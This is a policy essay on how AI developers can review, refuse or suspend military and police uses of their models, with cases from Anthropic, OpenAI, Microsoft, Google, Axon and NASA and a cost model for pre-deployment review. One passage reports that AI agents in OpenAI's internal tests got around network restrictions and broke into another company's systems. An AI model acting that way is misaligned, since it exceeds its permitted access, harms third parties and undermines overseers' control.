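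The contractor might then have had conflicting agreements, one with Anthropic that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and one with the Pentagon that permitted any lawful use. If the Pentagon's lawyers approved a mass surveillance programme, the contractor could not satisfy both. It would probably side with the Pentagon, which pays it, and might prefer that Anthropic never heard about the programme. Tillipman notes that a developer that supplies the Pentagon through a contractor has different leverage from one that deals with it directly.

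Before signing, a developer can try to close the gap by requiring the integrator to copy the developer's limits on use into the government contract, pass on regular reports of use, and let the developer ask the customer questions directly. The integrator cannot promise all of this alone, since the Pentagon has to accept the limits and agree to release any classified reports.

A cloud company that only resells a model creates a similar gap. The Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. Microsoft offers the models to its own customers through Azure, under its own terms, so an OpenAI reviewer who looked for military users only among OpenAI's direct customers could have missed the Pentagon.

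The tests broke a rule only if Microsoft had promised OpenAI that it would impose OpenAI's usage policy on its customers. If it had, it should have refused the Pentagon or asked for an exception. If not, OpenAI's ban never covered one of the main routes to its models, though a member of the public who read the policy would probably have assumed it did. The two companies' agreement would show which is true. Microsoft's records of the tests, and of what it told OpenAI about them, would show whether OpenAI's safety staff had a chance to object.

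OpenAI's 2026 red lines appear in its own agreement with the Pentagon, so they may not cover an OpenAI model that the Pentagon gets from Microsoft. OpenAI could clarify this by saying whether its limits apply to every military customer, whichever company makes the sale.

### The question about Venezuela

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what Claude did or whether the military had accessed it through Palantir. The military had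 previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

Anthropic knew in general terms what the Pentagon did with its model. In February, it listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. It would not say whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. The company must have based that confidence on what other people told it, or on seeing no sign of a violation.

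The first public account of the exchange with Palantir came from a senior administration official, who said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the way the Anthropic executive asked implied disapproval because "people were shot". Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died.

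Anthropic denied this account. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and had spoken to industry partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The court papers give a slightly different account. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned whether Claude's use in an operation was proper. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Lin found that the official record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else.

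At the July hearing, Harlow told Lin that the question had been whether it was right to use Claude in the operation. He said the exact wording was unsuitable for the public record, and that the contractor had become concerned "by the mere asking", in Parloff's paraphrase. Michael Mongan, a lawyer for Anthropic, replied that even if the government's account was correct, one executive had asked another company a question and nobody had tried to interfere. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use.

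These accounts can be partly reconciled. An executive might have asked how well Claude had worked, which Anthropic would call a technical question, and a Palantir colleague might have taken it as a moral objection. But if the executive asked whether the raid was a proper use of Claude, Anthropic's February denial was wrong. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic itself submitted to the appeals court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, while also suggesting that the episode was a misunderstanding.

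It is also unclear when the executive asked. The official quoted in February said the question was whether the military had used Claude, which suggests that it came after the raid. Michael's memo and Harlow's remarks place it during active operations. If they are right, the Pentagon had more reason to wonder what Anthropic would do next, even though the company could not have switched Claude off.

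The message from one executive to the other, or dated notes if they spoke by phone, would settle most of this dispute. The government could show this record to a judge in private and release the wording without the operational details. Palantir's report to the Pentagon would show whether Anthropic's question caused the alarm or Palantir's account of it did. An investigator would need the usage logs to find out what Claude did during the raid, and Anthropic does not have them.

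## What lets a safety team stop a use

A developer that could read every classified prompt would still need someone with the authority to act on what it read. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act when they should have. By this definition, a safety team that can only write a critical memo has no control over a sale, and neither does an outside expert who can only publish a report.

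Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject. Much of their evidence consists of fifty historical analogies, from football referees to bank supervisors, and they accept that theory cannot show their proposals would work. But they offer a test of company promises that anyone can apply. A company that says someone can stop its AI should provide:

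- the name of the person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that somebody has used, or tested with an independent observer present, or an admission that neither has happened

OpenAI's promise to keep cleared researchers "in the loop" at the Pentagon has a date, but OpenAI hasn't named who is responsible, published any figures or shown that the power to stop a use has been tested. Microsoft has published more, including a yearly count of its reviews and the refusal over traffic stops, but it doesn't say who owns these decisions or how many proposals were changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of changed decisions is more informative than the number of stopped uses. Frequently stopping uses may mean that reviewers are alert, or that sales staff keep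 bringing them bad deals.

To pass this test for military and police uses, a company would need to meet eight conditions:

1. Sales staff must refer certain cases to the safety team early.
2. The team can get the facts.
3. A use cannot start until the team has answered.
4. Only a named executive can overrule the team, and the company records it.
5. The team's jobs, pay and budget do not depend on the sale.
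6. The contract lets the company refuse or suspend a use.
7. The company has the technical means to do so.
8. The company can bear the customer's retaliation.

Once a customer has started using the system, a safety team needs both a suspension clause and an off switch to stop the use. It needs neither to prevent a sale, because the company can decline to sign.

### Referral and facts

Salespeople on commission have little reason to send a promising contract to people who might block it. Without a referral rule, the safety team mostly sees deals that sales staff already doubted, and misses the ones they most wanted to sign. The company therefore has to require referral, with triggers that leave salespeople little to interpret. "Refer every contract with an armed force, intelligence agency or police force before we bid" is a better rule than "Refer anything that raises ethical concerns", because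 salespeople can follow it by reading the customer's name and don't have to raise concerns about their own deals. It will bring in plenty of contracts for email and spreadsheets, but a reviewer can clear those in minutes.

Staff may also ignore a referral rule. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review their most capable models before first release or "downstream deployment". But Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

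If Campbell is right, Microsoft already had the model and could launch it without waiting for the board's answer. A review of military uses could fail in the same way, even though the board reviewed models rather than customers' uses. To guard against this, a safety team could pull 20 government contracts a quarter that nobody had referred to it and check whether any should have been.

Once a case arrives, the team needs the draft contract, a description of the work, a way to question the customer, and time to understand what it learns. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI took about two months to recognise a problem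 on its own computers, and a developer that receives a quarterly count of flagged requests from a classified network could easily take longer.

Information also has to reach somebody who must reply. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports on emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If nobody has to answer a safety team's objection by a set date, managers can defeat it by not replying.

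### Silence, exemptions and overrides

Alex Turner's proposal to limit Google's government contracts went unanswered for 26 days, and then Google signed a contract. If Google had been unable to sign until the proposal was answered, the people who wanted the contract would have had a reason to press for an answer.

If the default is no, an overworked or hostile team could block a sale by never reviewing it. To prevent this, the case could go to the executive who hears overrides if the reviewers have not answered after, say, ten working days. The use would still be on hold until it was approved, but the reviewers could not delay it indefinitely.

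The company also has to control exemptions from safety review. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Elon Musk, who brought the case, runs a competitor, but Murati gave her account under oath. A written exemption signed by the lawyer who granted it would have let her check the claim quickly.

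Advice can achieve little once a chief executive has made up his mind, as happened at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board, whose 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, spent more than a year on a plan for Taser-armed drones. In the spring of 2022 Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Knowing that Axon could ignore them, the members also specified the controls a trial would need.

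After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan on 2 June to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. It got two days' notice, according to flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, and its members pleaded with Smith to hold back. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith said he was pressing ahead because the drones might save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Nine members resigned on 6 June, including Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, and Axon halted the project.

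The resignations achieved what the vote had not, but the members could resign only once. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon had replaced the board with a council that is led by one of its own executive vice presidents and advises on "a limited number of products per year". The old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. In July 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use. That September it was still exploring armed drones but had none for sale.

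Earlier, the same board had persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras. An advisory board can therefore do good, but only while the company is willing to listen.

Under an override rule, Smith could still have overruled the review board himself, because he ran the company. But he would at least have had to write down that he had read its 8–4 vote against a far smaller trial, and why he was going further. For a chief executive's own projects, the board of directors should probably hold the power to overrule reviewers. Microsoft may have needed such a rule too, if Satya Nadella did personally support the arrangement with Unit 8200.

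Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write the record before they act. It should show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary, and a supervisor would see everything, including the names of junior staff who objected. For secret programmes, they would classify the record's contents but not its existence. An AI company could then publish a line such as "12 March: chief operating officer overruled the safety team on one defence contract". The company's directors would then know whom to question, and no enemy would learn anything useful.

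### Jobs, pay and budgets

Reviewers who fear for their jobs may approve a sale they would otherwise oppose. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics workers, mostly inside technology companies. They struggled to get attention in firms organised around product launches. Their results were hard to express in the metrics used to set bonuses, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they had spent months getting to know. These conditions made raising a concern a considerable personal risk.

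In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns, which included military work and surveillance. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even fairly senior people often lacked the power to resolve a concern. Both studies rely on what volunteers said about their own workplaces, and people with a grievance may be more eager to talk. Neither study can show how often reviewers stop a harmful project, though both are better evidence of how objections fail.

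Managers can also put pressure on reviewers without threatening anyone. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kent Walker, then Google's top lawyer, met the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Jen Gennai, who ran the responsible innovation team, recalled his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line", according to a New York Times report carried by Communications Today. Walker had already told the council that releasing AI was the company's priority, so a member who said no would have been opposing the chief executive.

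A company that closes a safety team no longer needs to overrule it. Microsoft closed its AI Ethics & Society team in 2023, although Digital Trends noted that the company seemed to want responsible-AI experts to work regularly with teams across the business. OpenAI dissolved both its Superalignment team and its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, was offered the chance to look for another job at OpenAI but found none that would let her continue that work.

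Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays the pension. For a company's own safety staff, that will always be the company, but it can keep the sales department out of both decisions. It could fix the safety team's budget for two years, let only the board of directors remove the team's leader, and avoid tying the team's bonuses to contract revenue.

### NASA after Columbia

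NASA has done more than most organisations to separate the people who raise safety concerns from the people who must meet deadlines. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not true in practice. The inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster had described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough people, independence or authority.

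The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly despite failing a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so its engineers could refuse a waiver without hurting their own budget. NASA later adopted a version of this, with separate lines of authority for engineering and safety.

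The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the tank that might shed foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, explaining that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which does not prove Griffin right, since a bad decision can turn out well. But Scolese and O'Connor had put their objections on record, and everyone knew that Griffin had accepted the risk.

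NASA did much worse with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built under a NASA contract to carry astronauts. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the space station with two people aboard, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. Formally declaring a mishap would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation, but NASA did not do so. A safety panel later found that it had been unclear for far too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

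The Commercial Crew Program, which managed Boeing's contract, first investigated itself. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the costs were about a hundred times the threshold for NASA's most serious class of mishap, but concern for the programme's reputation influenced the decision not to declare one. NASA declared one in February 2026, some 20 months after the flight. An AI company could make the same mistake if it gave its safety team full authority over "sensitive" contracts and let the sales department decide which contracts were sensitive.

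Starliner's managers had another reason to play down bad news. Aerospace America reported that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its astronauts at times overrode technical concerns. Witnesses described a widespread belief that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". SpaceQ reported that people saw leaders at both NASA and Boeing as dismissive of dissent. NASA had also supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence, and independence was of limited use to engineers who did not know enough about the thrusters.

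NASA still made the right decision. It brought Starliner home empty in September 2024, and the two astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. Having a second spacecraft made the decision not to use Starliner much easier. A second supplier likewise makes it easier for a safety team to suspend a military service.

### Clauses, switches and retaliation

If a contract gives the company no right to suspend a use, a team that discovers abuse may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal to stop it. The Project Nimbus contract reportedly went further and barred Google and Amazon from cutting off particular Israeli government bodies. A right to suspend also needs detail, or the two sides will argue about it while the use continues. Rosenbacke and colleagues would specify what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts, who can extend it and how the other side can appeal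 quickly.

These rules were written for supervisors inside AI laboratories, but a military contract could adapt them. The head of safety could suspend one category of use for 72 hours on written evidence. A named executive would have to approve any extension, and the Pentagon could appeal within a week to an arbitrator with a security clearance. The contract could also exempt missile defence altogether. That would address Emil Michael's fear of a supplier pulling out in the middle of an operation, but it would leave the safety team with no power over the exempt uses.

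A right to suspend a use has little effect if nobody can carry out the suspension, as on an air-gapped network. Approvals before launch also need technical enforcement. Companies can program their systems to block a new customer or model until two authorised people have approved it. Such a lock would have prevented Microsoft from launching GPT-4 in India by accident or out of impatience, though an executive could still have ordered someone to remove the lock.

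A developer could check whether it can cut off access by suspending a test account each year while an outside observer watches. It might find that access through its own cloud ends in four minutes, while a copy held by an integrator keeps working for three weeks. It would be better to discover that delay in a drill than while trying to stop a military unit from using the model to choose targets.

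All this can still fail if the customer can ruin the company. If a firm earns 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon, its managers will be tempted to override every serious veto by its safety team. Even a company with plenty of other customers can suffer, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon is a single huge buyer, and it has legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Axon is less vulnerable because its customers buy separately. More than 95% of American state and local police agencies use its products, but one angry police chief can do little to it.

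A company can reduce its exposure by limiting how much of its revenue comes from any one government, or by refusing early, as Google did with the drone contest. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that stops that would disadvantage one laboratory should take effect only after an agreed number have signed up. The Pentagon would then find it harder to punish one supplier and move to the next. But a single large company that stayed out could take all the work, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting rules will need legislation.

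### Safety committees and embedded evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given certain people formal power over their models. Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that under OpenAI's early safety plan, executives decided whether a model was safe to deploy and the board could reverse their decisions. The company's Safety and Security Committee, led by computer scientist Zico Kolter, can now halt a model's release. That power appears in the agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025.

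Critics doubt that OpenAI's directors are independent enough. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that only two of the 11 directors of its nonprofit foundation, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the board of the company the foundation is supposed to control. Because Kolter is not a company director, he has no duty to seek higher profits, so his position is better protected than most.

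The committee's published power concerns releases, so it probably does not cover a customer's new use of an existing model, such as the Pentagon using an ordinary model to build files on protesters. But if OpenAI trained a special version for the military to refuse less often, as the disputed Pentagon amendment appeared to require, the committee could reasonably call that a release and insist on reviewing it.

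Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safeguards to what a model can do and goes slightly further on contracts. The 2024 version required a designated officer to check major contracts for consistency with the policy. But the policy was about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a contract for domestic surveillance could be consistent with it. Anthropic does not appear to have published a rule giving the officer power over customers' uses in general.

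Both companies also gave outside organisations access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

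Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that banks do not pay their examiners directly, and that bank supervisors can question a bank, then warn it, then order it to freeze a product. Writing in October, they could find no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

There is no public sign that the evaluators' work covers customers' uses. Employee-like access would tell them little about classified uses, since Anthropic's own staff could not read the Pentagon's prompts. But with permission to read the company's files, evaluators could count how many government deals the safety team had opposed and how many of those the company had signed anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for this kind of number.

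### Cases against conditions

| Case | Conditions in place | Conditions missing or unclear | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: police face recognition, disclosed 2019 | Referral; a clear account of the use | A published override rule | The use at traffic stops never began |
| Google: AI for lending decisions, 2020 | Referral before signing; sales staff had to wait | A published override rule | Google put off a potentially large market |
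| Axon: Taser drones, 2022 | A promise to consult; facts about the small trial | Facts about the school plan; a default of no; a check on the chief executive | Nine members resigned and Axon paused |
| Deployment Safety Board: GPT-4 in India | A duty to review before release | A technical lock on launch | Microsoft reportedly launched first |
| NASA: Discovery, 2006 | Independent engineers; a named override on the record | None obvious | NASA launched over two objections, and the crew returned safely |
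| NASA: Starliner, 2024 | A safety office with its own authority; another way home | Automatic referral; full facts; a clear decision-maker | The programme investigated itself, and the capsule returned empty |
| Microsoft: Unit 8200, 2025 | A right to suspend, and the means | Early facts; possibly referral | Microsoft disabled services after about three years of reported use |
| Google: classified agreement, 2026 | Unclear whether reviewers saw it | A veto over lawful uses; sole control of filters | Google signed |
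| Anthropic: Pentagon, 2026 | A right to refuse new terms | Sight of prompts; an off switch; safety from retaliation | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer |

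## Which uses need a check first

A safety team could not examine every use before it began, even if it had the power to stop any of them, so it would have to choose which ones to review beforehand. Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. A government can require a factory to fit a filter before it opens, or let the neighbours sue if the smoke makes them ill.

### Shavell's four factors

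Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out the standard theory, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety rules that apply in advance with liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused. Four factors determine which works better:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If a factory understands its chimney better than a regulator does, it is better to let the factory choose its precautions and pay for any damage.
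2. Whether the people who cause harm can pay for it. A firm with $1 million has no more to fear from a $50 million claim than from a $1 million one.
3. Whether victims will sue. They may not if each has lost only a little, if years have passed, or if they cannot tell who was responsible.
4. What each method costs to run. A regulator has to check everyone, whereas courts deal only with the cases that victims bring.

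Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied these factors to a lawyer who copies a chatbot's mistake into a court brief. Three of them favour liability, because developers know their own precautions better than a regulator does, lawsuits tend to cost less than running an agency, and a rich developer could pay a client's moderate losses. The main argument for regulation was that many victims of a chatbot's errors would never sue.

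The answer is different for military uses. A pre-deployment review resembles regulation because it happens before any harm. Notifying the safety team afterwards resembles liability but is weaker, because a notice doesn't require anyone to pay anything.

When the customer is the US government, the chance of a lawsuit matters far more than the ability to pay damages. A family abroad that loses its house in a strike may never learn that a model helped choose the target, and even if it does, the government may be immune from suit. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, Alex Turner's proposal for Google, cites a 2026 case in which a US appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The victims could sue the contractor but not the government. Turner notes that no court has yet held an AI provider liable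 on similar grounds.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how much caution can weaken when people can't pay for all the harm they cause or might not be sued for it. Suppose a contractor's mistake could do $10 million of harm, but the contractor has only $4 million and victims sue half the time. It would pay $2 million on average after an accident, so it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $2 million. In this model, combining liability with regulation usually works best. The rules set a minimum level of care, and the fear of a lawsuit leads those who create larger risks to do more. But a secret targeting programme is close to the extreme case in which victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing, and only the rules make people take care.

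The developer and the government user each know things the other doesn't. Shavell considers a case in which only the regulator knows about a danger common to everyone, while each party alone knows its own circumstances. That fits military AI quite well. The developer may know that its model mistranslates a dialect, and the intelligence unit knows what it plans to do with the translations. If the unit underestimates the fault, it will take too little care, which a review before deployment can correct.

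No team could review every routine task on the Pentagon's AI portal in advance, so the effort of checking favours informing safety teams about everyday work afterwards. Shavell's factors therefore support treating uses differently, with review before deployment for those whose victims are unlikely to hold anyone to account.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability is in some respects "actively perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan calls for regulation in advance by government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts, but a company's own safety team is neither.

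### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the answer can change from one use to another. It has six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the use turns out to be harmful.
- *H* is the harm in dollars if it does.
- *q* is the share of that harm that prior review would prevent.
- *r* is the chance that a later notice leads the company to stop the use.
- *s* is the share of the harm already done by then.
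- *D* is the cost of delaying the use for a review.

The expected harm is *p* times *H*. Prior review prevents a share *q* of it. Later notice prevents a share *r*(1 − *s*), because a notice doesn't always lead to a stop, and a stop cannot undo what has already happened. Review should come first when the extra harm it prevents is worth more than the delay:

*pH* × (*q* − *r*(1 − *s*)) > *D*

The figures below are guesses chosen to illustrate the method, not estimates for any real programme.

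| | Translation | Target selection | Target selection, reviewers see little |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *H* | $1 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| *q* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| *r* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *s* | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *D* | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gain from reviewing first | $220 | $6.7 million | $200,000 |
| Better choice | Notice | Review | Notice, narrowly construed |

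Informing the safety team afterwards is enough for translation, where the expected harm is only $1,000. Review before deployment would prevent $700 of that harm and notice afterwards would prevent $480, so reviewing first would prevent an extra $220 of harm at a cost of $10,000.

For target selection, the expected harm is $10 million, and 95% of it would occur before anyone could act on a notice. Review would prevent $7 million of that harm, while notice would prevent only $300,000. The $6.7 million difference easily justifies a delay that costs $1 million.

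If the reviewers of the same targeting system can see very little, perhaps because the work is secret, they might prevent only 5% of the harm. Review then gains $200,000 and fails the test. But this is a poor argument for notice, which would still leave 97% of the expected harm. The formula compares only review and notice, and turning the work down may be the best choice here. The company could also insist on more information. With these figures, review passes the test once the reviewers can prevent more than 13% of the harm.

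Under the model, a change of use can call for a new check even if the software stays the same. Suppose the army that bought a translation service for equipment manuals starts using it on intercepted phone messages. Errors are no more common than before, but a single error could now do $100 million of harm instead of $1 million. The gain from review rises from $220 to $22,000, which is more than the $10,000 cost of delay, so the new use needs a check first.

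A company can also review a use and then ask for regular notices. If notices catch the same proportion of whatever the reviewers miss, adding a review to the notices is worth about $360 for translation, $6.8 million for targeting, and $485,000 for targeting that the reviewers can barely see, so none of the three results changes.

Much of the dispute over military AI can be described as disagreement about the values in this formula, so people could accept the formula and still reject each other's conclusions. Hegseth thinks delay is very harmful. The Google employees who wanted to refuse all classified work thought reviewers could prevent almost nothing on an air-gapped network. People who trust the Pentagon's own testers think little risk remains for a company to find.

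### What the model leaves out

The formula doesn't determine who has the right to apply it. Someone who believes elected officials should decide how the military fights will object to a company's veto no matter how much harm it prevents. The expense of a review also won't make mass surveillance acceptable to someone who thinks it is wrong.

A model that counts only the uses a company stops also leaves out deterrence, so it could undervalue both review and notice. A commander who knows that the supplier will receive a report may avoid a use that the supplier would stop, and a salesperson who knows that reviewers will read a proposal may never submit a bad one. In Shavell's theory, liability prevents accidents only because people anticipate it.

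The model also treats a dollar of delay for the Pentagon as equal to a dollar of harm to a family abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, point out that preventing harm and responding to it afterwards put costs on different people. Developers initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers. When the law responds only after harm, the victims initially bear the cost and must seek compensation, which is hardest for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

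Curl and Rozenshtein also see an advantage in waiting, because people can learn from actual harms and adjust the rules. Prevention depends on predicting harms, and rules based on bad predictions can block harmless uses. The formula does not count the benefit of using notice after deployment to improve the next review. It also leaves out the value of good uses that reviewers wrongly reject, unless the company adds this to the cost of delay.

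A company has no good way to estimate the chance that a secret targeting system will go wrong. It can more easily sort contracts by features a reviewer can recognise, such as whether the system helps to choose targets.

### Turner's two tracks

Turner, who resigned after Google signed its classified agreement, has a framework that sorts government contracts by two standards. The first requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force. Google's agreement reportedly contains a similar phrase, but Turner specifies that an identifiable person must independently judge the target and the risk to bystanders. A system fails this standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to judge them, even if an officer approves every one. Automatic defences against incoming weapons are exempt.

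The second standard forbids using AI to build profiles or risk scores of people from bulk data unless those people are already specific subjects of an investigation or known parties to an armed conflict. It covers data an agency has bought as well as data it has collected. The agency also needs a judge's order for Americans and for anyone on American soil.

If a contract might plausibly involve either standard, a review body has to examine it before the company signs. The body has ten business days from when it confirms that it has all the documents, and can extend this by another ten. Other government contracts, such as those for logistics or maintenance, can start as soon as the company signs them, and the body reviews them within 15 business days afterwards. For target selection and translation, the two tracks give the same results as the model.

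Turner would handle the third case, in which reviewers see little, by keeping targeting and profiling systems off air-gapped networks. Customers could run these systems only in the company's cloud, or on their own premises with a live connection that lets the company monitor and suspend use. On an air-gapped network, customers would get a model built for one approved task, with its other abilities removed as far as possible and a licence that expires after 12 months.

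The company's chief scientist appoints the review body's seven members. At least four come from AI research and two from the teams that work with government customers. The seventh comes from outside AI research and engineering, and might be a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. The members from the government teams cannot review their own teams' deals. Only two or three members hold top-secret clearances, so that most of the body can serve without the government's permission.

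The body advises on contracts but cannot block them. Turner wanted terms that executives might accept, so he left the final decision with them, gave Google's cloud division two seats and kept the delays short. He also argued that a record of careful review could help Google show it had not been negligent if someone sued it over a military use.

Executives who overrule the body must explain why in writing. Each year, the company's AI staff are told how many overrides there were, whether the chief scientist or the chief executive made the decision, and whether the body still disagreed. This report is not public, and the findings stay confidential.

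The body has binding power only over the systems that monitor high-risk uses and the company's ability to suspend those uses. Nobody can remove or change either without its approval. Managers can still use the normal review process to adjust what the model refuses to do. Turner makes this exception because the rest of the framework depends on monitoring. Reviewers would have nothing to review if managers could switch it off for an important customer.

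### One contract, from draft to dispute

Suppose an army wants a model to read intercepted phone messages and rank the callers as possible targets. The sales team sends the draft contract to the review body. A member from AI research sees that the contract involves both standards, so the company cannot sign it yet.

The ten days begin only once the army has supplied its documents, including the legal analysis of how it will use the system. Two members with clearances read the secret details and tell the other five, in unclassified terms, that each officer would have about 20 seconds to judge each name. On the ninth day, the body finds that the contract does not meet the first standard.

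The chief scientist hears within two business days and has two more to decide whether to go ahead or pass the case to the chief executive. The company might ask the army to give each officer ten minutes per name and a second source of evidence, and the army might agree. If it refuses, the chief executive can still sign, but only after explaining why in writing. (Another clause allows 30 days for such explanations. It presumably concerns contracts that are already running, but Turner should have made this clear.)

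Suppose the chief executive signs and five of the seven members still object. Because the case concerns the use of force, five votes are enough to send the dispute to a committee of the company's board, which does not have to act. The override appears in the yearly report. An engineer assigned to the project can ask about its status, learn that executives overruled the reviewers, and refuse to work on it.

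Six months later, the army asks the company to turn off its monitoring, complaining that it slows the system down. This time the chief executive needs the body's approval, and four members can refuse. If the monitoring then shows officers approving a name every three seconds, the company must be able to suspend the service within 72 hours, though the chief scientist and the chief executive decide whether to do so.

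Even with the ten-day extension, the review and the chief scientist's decision would take at most 24 business days after the documents arrived. In the model's targeting case, a delay of that length would outweigh the benefit of the review only if it cost more than about $280,000 a day.

### Objections to the framework

The Pentagon would probably refuse these terms. The framework rejects "all lawful use" as a sufficient standard, requires the government to show the company's lawyers and cleared reviewers the legal opinions behind each sensitive use, and calls for a neutral outside auditor. Anthropic asked for much less and lost the Pentagon's business, and Turner himself writes that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all".

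However, a company needs the customer's consent for only part of the framework. Without it, the company can still appoint seven reviewers, make sales staff wait for them and count overrides. It could also apply the full terms to police forces and foreign governments, which the framework covers and which have less power to punish a supplier. If the Pentagon refused those terms, the company would mostly lose information. Without the legal opinions or the monitoring, its reviewers might prevent too little harm to justify the delay.

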